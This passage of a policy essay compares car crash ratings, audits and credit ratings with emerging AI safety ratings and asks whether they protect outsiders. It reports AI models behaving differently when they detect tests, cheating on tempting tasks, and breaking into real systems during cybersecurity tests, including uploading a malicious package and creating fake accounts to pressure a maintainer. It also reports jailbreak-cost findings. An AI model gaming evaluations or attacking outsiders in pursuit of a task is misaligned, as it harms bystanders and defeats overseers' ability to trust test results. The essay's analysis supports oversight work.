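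Those pauses delayed OpenAI while its rivals were free to keep going. But they were short, and the second followed a failure that could have hurt OpenAI itself. A company that expects lawsuits and new regulation after an accident has selfish reasons to stop for eleven days. OpenAI hasn't yet faced the harder test of whether to stop for six months with a competitor close behind.

Anthropic gave up sales more directly in April, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much-improved hacking skills, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. Many other customers would presumably have paid for it, and some would have used it to attack people with no connection to Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of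 the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

A developer that is months ahead gives up less by holding a model back, because it can wait a while and still be first to sell it. Shleifer's richer owners can similarly afford to be ethical. Waiting is harder for a developer that is behind, as xAI was with Grok, because it gives up more. The limited release also brought Anthropic favourable publicity and close work with large organisations, so the net cost may have been lower than the lost sales.

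The restriction on general sale lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This made the product worse for some customers, including honest security testers who wanted the stronger model's help. Anthropic now faced the same problem as the garage, because testers and criminals alike could try another developer if they disliked the weaker answers.

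## Do ratings and inspections stay honest, and do they count outsiders?

The New York garages inspected emissions for the state, but they earned much of their income from the drivers whose cars they tested. Other rating and inspection programmes pay the rater differently, and a few rate how safe a product is for people who didn't buy it. These programmes give some idea of what it would take to rate AI honestly and whether an honest rating would help non-customers.

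### Stars for the people inside

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began crash-testing cars to help shoppers in 1979. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) followed in 1997. It crashes cars carrying instrumented dummies and converts the readings into star ratings, which carmakers can advertise.

The Rover 100, a small car whose design dated from 1980, got one star in Euro NCAP's first round of tests, and Rover stopped making it about a year later. Five stars had seemed impossible in 1997, according to Just Auto, but in 2001 Renault's Laguna became the first car to get five for protecting adults. A decade after the first tests, 33 of the 34 models that Euro NCAP tested in a year got four or five stars.

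EU law also began to require crash tests for new models in 1998, so the star ratings can't explain all of the improvement in safety. But a legal test gives carmakers no reason to do more than pass, while a fifth star helps sell cars. Information should be most effective here, because the buyer will ride in the car himself (a large b) and can learn most of what he needs to know from the stars (a high λ).

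### Pedestrians and the fifth star

A carmaker can also make a car less dangerous to the people it hits, for example by leaving a gap between the bonnet and the engine so that the bonnet can bend when a head hits it. Euro NCAP tests this by firing dummy heads and legs at the front of the car, and awards up to 36 points. Until 2008 it published the result as a separate pedestrian rating of up to four stars.

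The pedestrian stars changed cars slowly. In 1997, 30% of the cars got one star and 70% got two. Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues, in *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, attribute those scores to coincidence more than engineering. In 2007, 65% still got two stars and 19% got three. Carmakers could have done better, since Citroën's C6, whose bonnet springs up when it hits someone, earned 28 points in 2005. Buyers could look up the pedestrian stars as easily as the others, so the slow progress is explained by a low s rather than by hidden quality.

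Van Ratingen (2008), then secretary general of Euro NCAP, explained in *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP* that good results for adult occupants were hiding poor ones for pedestrians. The programme would therefore give each car a single star rating from 2009. Adult protection would count for 50% of the score, child protection and pedestrian protection for 20% each, and safety equipment such as stability control for 10%.

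The weighting alone would have done little for pedestrians. Euro NCAP (2010) gave the Chevrolet Cruze 96% for adults, 84% for children, 34% for pedestrians and 71% for equipment, a weighted average of about 79%. With nothing at all for pedestrians, the Cruze would still have averaged 72%, and five stars required only 70%. What made the difference was a minimum score in each part, which Euro NCAP planned to raise in steps:

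| Rules for | Average needed for five stars | Pedestrian score needed for five stars | Older cars with five adult stars that would still get five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 70% | 25% | 18 of 60 |
| 2010 | 75% | 40% | 4 of 60 |
| 2012 | 80% | 60% | 0 of 60 |

The last column is van Ratingen's estimate for cars from 2005 to 2007 and reflects all the new requirements together. The Cruze kept its five stars in 2009, but Parkers reported that it, the Peugeot 5008 and the Citroën DS3 would each have got only four under the 2010 rules.

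Suppose a bonnet that is safer for pedestrians costs a carmaker $40 per car, and buyers who see a separate pedestrian score will pay $10 extra for a good one. The carmaker keeps the old bonnet. Now suppose the car needs the safer bonnet to get a fifth star, and buyers will pay $150 extra for that star because they want to protect their families. The carmaker fits the safer bonnet, even if none of its customers think about pedestrians.

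A combined star rating leads buyers who don't care about pedestrians to pay for pedestrian protection only if they don't look closely at the scores behind it. Euro NCAP publishes the four separate scores beneath the stars, so such a buyer could see that a four-star Cruze would protect his family as well as a five-star one. He would then have no reason to pay for the fifth star. Governments can help by tying financial incentives to the stars. In a presentation, van Ratingen mentions a Danish tax incentive for safer cars and a Swedish government policy on buying them for its fleet.

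Euro NCAP also has some independence from the firms it rates. It is run by bodies such as government road agencies, motoring clubs, consumer-testing groups and research centres funded by insurers. Staff from such bodies also helped to write its history, *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues). A carmaker can pay to have its own model tested, but it can't take a bad result to a more lenient rival, because European buyers don't look for anyone else's stars. Euro NCAP still needs carmakers' goodwill, and it phased in the minimums partly because too sudden a change might have discouraged them from putting cars forward.

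### Did the stars or the law protect pedestrians?

To sell a new model in the EU, a carmaker needs type approval, which is official confirmation that the model meets the legal standards. Since October 2005 those standards have included pedestrian-protection tests for new models, at first only for cars of up to 2.5 tonnes. The legal tests and Euro NCAP's both came from the same European committee's work, and Jakobsson and other Volvo engineers (2013) describe carmakers adding protection to meet both. BMW's 5 Series scored 2 points in its 2004 version and 28 in its 2010 version. The legal tests and the single star rating both took effect between those versions.

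The points do seem to track how badly pedestrians are hurt. Strandroth and colleagues compared 475 pedestrians hit by one-star or two-star cars on Swedish roads with speed limits of up to 50 km/h. Those hit by two-star cars had a 17% lower risk of death or any lasting impairment, and a 38% lower risk of death or a more serious impairment. On faster roads the stars made no significant difference. In a later Swedish study of about 1,200 pedestrians and 2,000 cyclists, *Correlation between Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results and Injury Severity* (2014), Strandroth, Sternlund and colleagues found that the biggest reduction was in pedestrians' head injuries, at 80 to 90%.

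Pastor, in *Correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP*, studied 7,576 suitable crashes involving rated cars from German police records for 2009 to 2011. A pedestrian hit by a car with 22 points had a 0.37% chance of dying, compared with 0.58% for a car with 5 points. Pastor estimates that if every car had scored 22, pedestrian deaths in the full records would have been 6% lower. The reduction is small because a softer car front can help in only a fifth of the fatal crashes. Many of the others happened on fast rural roads or killed people aged 65 or over.

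Part of the link may come from drivers, since careful drivers might choose cars with better ratings. Pastor also found that pedestrians fared better when cars with bigger engines hit them, and suspects that those cars have more careful drivers.

Pastor, one of the few researchers to test the 2005 law and the rating side by side, found that the law added no significant benefit beyond what the points already captured. This result doesn't clearly favour ratings over the law, because if the law made a carmaker soften a bonnet, the car would have scored more points, and Pastor's method would have credited the benefit to the score.

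Individual scores are better evidence. The Dacia Duster went on sale in 2010, well after the law took effect, and got only 10 points out of 36. The legal minimum was evidently far below a full score, so the rating is the likelier reason that BMW reached 28. But the Duster sold largely on its low price, and a carmaker whose customers won't pay for a fifth star has little to gain from protecting pedestrians to earn one. The legal minimum matters more for cars like that.

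### America's yellow box

NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety* reports that 7,080 pedestrians were killed and more than 71,000 injured in the United States in 2024. Yet for over forty years the agency's crash ratings covered only people inside the car. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) added pedestrian tests and adopted most of Euro NCAP's methods.

NHTSA's pedestrian safety tests were due to start with 2026 models. In April 2025 the carmakers' trade association asked for a delay of at least a year, noting that NHTSA had not yet published the test procedures. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) delayed the tests by one model year. The first results came out on 18 September 2026, and 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*.

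A yellow box on each model's page shows whether its result is a pass, a fail, pending or "not submitted". Passes are based on carmakers' own declarations. The box resembles Europe's scheme before 2009, because a carmaker that submits nothing still keeps its stars for protecting occupants. Buyers who followed Grossman's reasoning would assume the worst about a model without a result, but this would affect their choice only if they cared about the result. The new check on automatic braking for pedestrians has the same weakness. Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)* explains that such technology doesn't count towards a car's overall stars.

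The trade association itself complained that a pass or fail gives carmakers no reason to keep improving. NHTSA agreed that comparative scores would be useful but defended its checkmarks by pointing to the spread of the technologies it recommends. When it began recommending forward-collision warning in 2011, about 6% of vehicles had a system that met its criteria, and by 2023, 92% did. Automatic braking for an imminent crash went from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% of 2023 models.

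Those figures are weak evidence for the yellow box. A system that stops a driver from hitting the car in front protects the driver, so he has his own reason to want it. Twenty carmakers had also promised in 2016 to make automatic braking standard, and the sensors were getting cheaper.

Binding rules may also be delayed. A federal standard would require all new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians from September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 2031 for the major carmakers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that in preliminary tests, current systems struggled at high speeds and in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road-safety group that called the delay unnecessary.

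### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor. Auditors need recertification every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

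In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years they randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors from a common pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

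Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
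| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

When plants chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that only 7% of particle readings were above the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the reform changed how the same firms behaved. They still weren't perfectly honest, as the 39% figure shows.

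The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. This happened without any involvement from customers. The regulator could fine or close a plant, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the sample. Honest reports helped it choose which plants to act against, but if it had lacked the power to punish them, the reports might not have reduced pollution.

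Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed, and they think the reforms depend on each other. An assigned auditor will still skip readings if the fee doesn't cover the work, and a well-paid auditor will still want to please the plant if the plant can replace them. The researchers also raised the money for the pool, so a permanent scheme would need a levy or public funds.

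### A third rating agency

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's got worse as Fitch grew. Their grades went up on average, corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted default less well.

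A borrower with three agencies to choose from can more easily find one that will give it a generous rating, much as a New York driver can look for a lenient garage. But a link between Fitch's growth and ratings could also appear if Fitch grew fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) accounted for differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

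Stronger evidence suggests that who pays for ratings affects them. Günter Strobl and Han Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by borrowers appeared to have more business at stake.

Investors lose money when a credit rating is wrong, and within a few years they can see which borrowers defaulted. An agency that inflates its clients' ratings therefore risks its reputation with investors. An agency rating how AI treats non-customers would face less of this risk, since its readers would lose nothing if the ratings were wrong.

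### Volkswagen's test mode

A laboratory emissions test runs a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, so the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. Volkswagen's diesel software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice to the company. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog.

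Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen’s Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) puts the number of cars involved at 11 million. It adds that cutting these emissions tends to make an engine less efficient and that buyers can hardly ever check the emissions. Owners noticed only that their cars drove well. Their neighbours breathed the gases mixed with other exhaust, so they couldn't have traced the gases to a particular car, let alone to its software.

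The discovery was partly luck, because the research group that commissioned the tests, the International Council on Clean Transportation, expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Engineers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars with portable measuring equipment and found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. California's regulator and the Environmental Protection Agency pressed Volkswagen for an explanation for more than a year. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars, then confessed after the agencies threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels.

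Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra, whose research Kellogg Insight describes, studied roadside emissions measurements of 288,350 vehicles in Europe between 2000 and 2012. They estimate that tightening the standard by 1% raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72%, and that competition also raised it, though by less. Carmakers missed the standard most where meeting it would have cost too much or upset customers who wanted power. The estimate calls for some caution because a car can exceed a limit on the road without illegal software. Chopra sees no point in tighter standards unless regulators also get better at catching cheats, which is sensible advice even if some of those cars were not cheating.

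Volkswagen's 2016 US settlement set aside up to $10 billion to buy back cars and compensate owners, and $2.7 billion for projects to reduce nitrogen oxides, such as cleaner buses and trucks. Owners could claim thousands of dollars each, while people who had breathed the exhaust at best benefited from those projects.

### What an AI rating could copy

Gujarat's reform is probably the easiest to borrow. AI developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use it to pay randomly assigned evaluators and have someone else repeat a sample of their tests. Developers that expected bad results would opt out of a voluntary scheme, so the law would have to require the audits, as it did in Gujarat. Rotating auditors and threatening to decertify them wouldn't be enough, because Gujarat already had both rules when its auditors were inventing numbers.

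A minimum score like Euro NCAP's could help where buyers want a good rating for their own sake. A business choosing a chatbot might look for a grade that covers accuracy and data security, and the rater could withhold the top grade from any model that readily helps users harm others. This would do less to prevent voice-cloning fraud, because fraudsters will use a product even if it has the lowest rating, and keeping that product off the market requires a legal minimum standard.

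The Volkswagen case is a reason to test products as customers use them. An evaluator could open ordinary accounts without telling the developer, though this is harder to do convincingly with AI models that can recognise a test. The evaluator would also have to repeat the tests, because while a car keeps the bonnet it was sold with, a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight.

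## Can anyone rate how well AI protects outsiders?

AI's treatment of outsiders is harder to measure than the softness of a car's bonnet, but several organisations now publish safety ratings of AI companies or their models. A buyer who cares about strangers could use a rating to choose a developer, an insurer to set a premium, and a court to help decide whether a developer had been careless. The most obvious candidates for these uses are three ratings published between July and December 2026, although none tests voice-cloning products.

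### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, collected the evidence. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then graded each company in the domains they knew. The Institute averaged their grades within each of six domains, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score, on a scale where a C equals 2 and a B equals 3.

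| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
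| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The current-harms grade is the most relevant to strangers today. It covers how well models resist misuse, whether their output carries a watermark that helps people recognise it as AI-made, and what the company does for armed forces. But it also covers user privacy, which customers want for themselves. The existential safety grade covers a company's plans for keeping far more capable AI under control, which concerns everyone. The domains not shown deal with safety policies, governance and openness, which protect strangers only if they change how the company behaves.

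A buyer who looked only at current harms would prefer Z.ai and Alibaba to Meta, even though Meta scores higher overall. Averaging hides poor grades, just as good scores for occupants once hid poor ones for pedestrians in Euro NCAP's ratings. If the Institute capped each company's overall grade at its lowest domain grade, no company would get more than a D+.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, and the Institute admits that it "must assume official reports are truthful". It can't judge how well a company guards its models against theft, because companies rarely disclose that. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much they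 disagreed.

Two of the indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the Institute. One rewards answering its survey, and the other rewards endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised against developing superintelligence. Answering the survey can't have added much to a company's score, since Z.ai answered it and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba.

### The price of a jailbreak

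FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tests safeguards directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its July leaderboard, for which it ran the same automated attacks on four models to see whether the models would help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A model's score is an estimate of how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

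FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Finding an attack that worked on Grok in every domain cost $58.

This rating is almost entirely about protecting non-customers, because the victims of a chemical or cyber attack are rarely the attacker's fellow customers. It also doesn't rely on what a developer says about its own AI. But FAR.AI calls its results a floor on what attackers can achieve, since it tried only some of the known attacks and a skilled attacker would do better. The dollar figure measures how hard a jailbreak is to find, but not how many people will look for one or how much damage they will do with it.

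As with voice cloning, a buyer who switches from Grok to Claude out of concern for outsiders doesn't stop an attacker from choosing Grok. FAR.AI argues that security depends on the least protected of the capable models an attacker can use, which is a reason to raise the standard of those models. Its proposed minimum standard includes only defences that some developers already use.

### Refusing, but not too often

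Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that averages how often an AI model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Answering harmless requests matters because nobody would buy a model that refused everything, even though it would never help a terrorist. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and sells its analysis to businesses, launched the index on 1 December. It combines five sets of tests and lists 56 models.

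If a score gave refusing harmful requests twice the weight of answering harmless ones, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score (2 × 95 + 80)/3 = 90. A model that refused 85% and answered all the harmless ones would also score 90, although it would comply with three times as many harmful requests. Buyers would benefit from the second model's extra answers, but strangers would bear the extra risk. Because models with the same score could pose very different risks to strangers, anyone concerned about strangers would need to check the refusal rate separately.

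Artificial Analysis starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It leaves others for future versions, including sexual images made without consent, sycophancy, and malicious actions by AI agents. So the current score wouldn't cover the photographs on X altered to undress people, or the case of the man who fell out with his sister.

| | Future of Life Institute | FAR.AI | Artificial Analysis |
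|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Nine companies | Four models | 56 models |
| Evidence | Documents, benchmarks, news reports and survey answers | Its own attacks | Models' answers to harmful and harmless requests |
| Who pays | Mainly donors | Mainly donors and grant-makers | A company with business customers |
| What concerns strangers | Parts of most domains | Nearly everything | Most of the refusal tests, though some cover self-harm |

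Unlike the factories in Gujarat, the developers can't choose a more lenient rater for any of these tables. But industry has some influence on the newest index. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build AI models, helped draw up its list of risks, and its industry partners identified the harms that concerned them most.

### The best company and an unsafe one

The ratings sometimes disagree because they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI the same grade for risk assessment, a C+. Yet FAR.AI estimated that jailbreaking Google's model would cost less than a fortieth as much as jailbreaking Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The reviewers graded how thoroughly each company looks for danger, while FAR.AI measured whether the companies' safeguards worked.

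On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first in July. Part of the index's evidence on current harms comes from the Center's benchmarks.

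These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The index ranks Anthropic above eight other companies, but gives it only a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety. The Center's statement criticises Anthropic, without comparing it with other companies, for warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally, which the index's reviewers criticised too. A ranking can tell a firm choosing a chatbot which developer is the most careful, but a government deciding whether to allow AI that improves itself needs to know whether even that developer is careful enough.

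The reviewers also faulted Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its model and an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the armed forces had used the system, but that such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the Institute's research, told Krishan (2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*) that these limits apply to types of use, not results, so even a mistake by Claude would not have broken them. A rating that checks only whether a company keeps its own rules can therefore miss the worst harm to outsiders.

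### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but AI models often detect tests without being programmed to. A model might then behave better than usual, as the cars did, or it might misinterpret the test and behave worse.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the second pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling an agent only that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the test's true purpose moved the score substantially in one direction, while telling it a false purpose moved it in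 the other. A ranking based on such tests could partly reflect how well each model guesses what the examiner wants.

Anthropic's newer models may show the first pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark.

| | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
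|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model cheats 1.7 times as often as the newer one without the line, and more than seven times as often with it. A rater whose tests are obviously tests could therefore greatly overstate the improvement. The researcher calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single kind of task.

Developers know that a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to check whether Claude Mythos 5.2 was treating a situation as a test and letting that influence its choices. Anthropic found strong evidence of this in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic's report for giving almost no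 estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

How often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable measure of how often it recognises a test. The evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it. The problem also applies to Chinese models, which had nearly caught up with American ones at recognising tests by June, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

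One remedy is to make the tests look like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes starting from real conversations, with identifying details removed, and seeing how an unreleased model would handle them. This is sensible, but an outside rater doesn't have those conversations and would have to ask the company it was rating for them.

### Updates and settings

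A model's rating can go out of date within weeks. On the security company F5's monthly leaderboard, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 78 points between consecutive runs (*CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, 2026). OpenAI may have improved its safeguards, or the test may give unstable results. Either would be a problem for a firm that signed a year's contract based on one score. The two models that did best on FAR.AI's leaderboard in July had successors by mid-November.

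A rater can deal with updates by testing every release. Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI, has published 78 model reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Unlike most misuse ratings, the tracker also measures how often an agent cheats unprompted on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs. Gray Swan isn't entirely independent of the companies it rates, since one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

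A model's safety also depends on how each customer sets it up. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models without any separate safety filter. A hospital that adds a good filter to an open-weight model may have a safer system than the one Artificial Analysis scored, while a criminal can download the same model and retrain it to refuse less. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of AI agents' behavior, but that comparison can't show how each customer's version will behave.

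Results also depend on how persistent the user is, so a rater who stops at the first refusal may pass a chatbot that would later help with a dangerous request. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), investigators from the US Government Accountability Office found that four leading chatbots refused dangerous requests at first but later gave usable help.

### Break-ins during safety tests

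Tests meant to measure AI models' danger harmed outsiders in the summer of 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

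Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but it blamed the models' behavior as well as the faulty connection. It concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

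The owners of those systems were non-customers who had no part in the tests and no way to inspect them. The developers employ some of the world's best-informed people on AI risk, yet they failed to check whether the systems under attack were real or imaginary. A buyer judging the same risk from a sales brochure or a published score would have had far less information.

None of the three ratings would have given much warning. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. FAR.AI measures whether people can misuse a model, not what the model does while trying to complete a task. Artificial Analysis has not yet added malicious actions by agents to its rating.

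A separate British case shows why a rater shouldn't rely on asking models about their values. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The Institute says no harm resulted. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that, in replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't lower the attack rate. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so it would have scored well on a questionnaire.

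Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would hold when they could attack a real stranger.

### Auditors and certificates

An auditor with access to a company's staff, records and unreleased models could learn much more than a rater with only an ordinary account. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes in Britain and the United States, already test some models before release. METR doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, so it avoids the conflict of interest that led Gujarat's auditors to invent readings. But it still depends on developers for access. OpenAI let METR see GPT-5's reasoning for a 2025 report on the model, but required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the text.

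The American government's tests are voluntary and narrow. Its agreements with the leading developers cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. They do not cover fraud or harassment, which are more common.

Miles Brundage, who wrote about competition and safety with Askell and Hadfield in 2019, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026 to promote deeper audits. The Institute proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's short outside tests with limited access, and the highest would be thorough enough for governments to rely on in a treaty. It wants to set standards for auditors and doesn't plan to audit companies itself.

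Companies can already buy a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. The standard requires a company to assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, including outsiders. But the certificate only confirms that the company has a suitable process, not that its model refuses to help a fraudster. The company also chooses and pays its certifier.

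AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents introduced in 2025, comes closer to testing the product. The start-up behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines the standard with audits and insurance. Unlike a certifier paid by the developer, an insurer that has to pay claims has a reason to want honest tests. But that reason applies only to losses its policies cover, so it doesn't extend to harm to strangers who can't trace or sue the developer.

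ElevenLabs, one of the voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports criticised, announced AIUC-1 certification and insurance for its voice agents in February 2026. Those agents talk to callers on behalf of businesses. The certificate doesn't show whether someone who clones a voice has the speaker's permission, which is what matters to the mother in the fraud case.

The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' safety policies sometimes lack independent audits. Anthropic has promised outside audits, and the Institute urged Google DeepMind and Meta to arrange them.

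### Who acts on the results?

Some large buyers ask for certificates. Microsoft has required ISO/IEC 42001 certification from certain suppliers whose AI it uses for sensitive purposes. This gives those suppliers a commercial reason to get certified, though Microsoft may mainly be protecting itself.

Public procurement could have a larger effect, because governments buy on behalf of people who might be harmed. So far, FAR.AI has only suggested that governments could require its minimum standard. The instructions that American agencies received in December 2025 for buying language models focused more on accuracy and ideological neutrality than on protecting outsiders.

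Insurers would struggle to use the ratings to set premiums. FAR.AI's figures imply that one model costs at least 240 times as much to jailbreak as another, but an insurer would also have to know how many people would pay each price, how often they would go on to cause harm, and how many victims would win damages. There are too few past claims to estimate these numbers. An insurer could still use the leaderboard to refuse cover to the weakest models, which takes much less information than setting an exact premium.

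A court could use a narrow test more easily than an overall grade. A victim could use such a test to show that a developer lacked a defence its rivals already used, which would help prove negligence. She would still need evidence about the version of the model that caused the harm and how the customer had set it up. A C+ awarded months earlier for a company's general conduct would provide very little evidence about either.

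Nobody has shown that any of the three ratings has affected sales, or that companies lose customers when their grades fall. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported the Institute's grades to business readers. Such publicity might influence a purchasing manager, but the article warned that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

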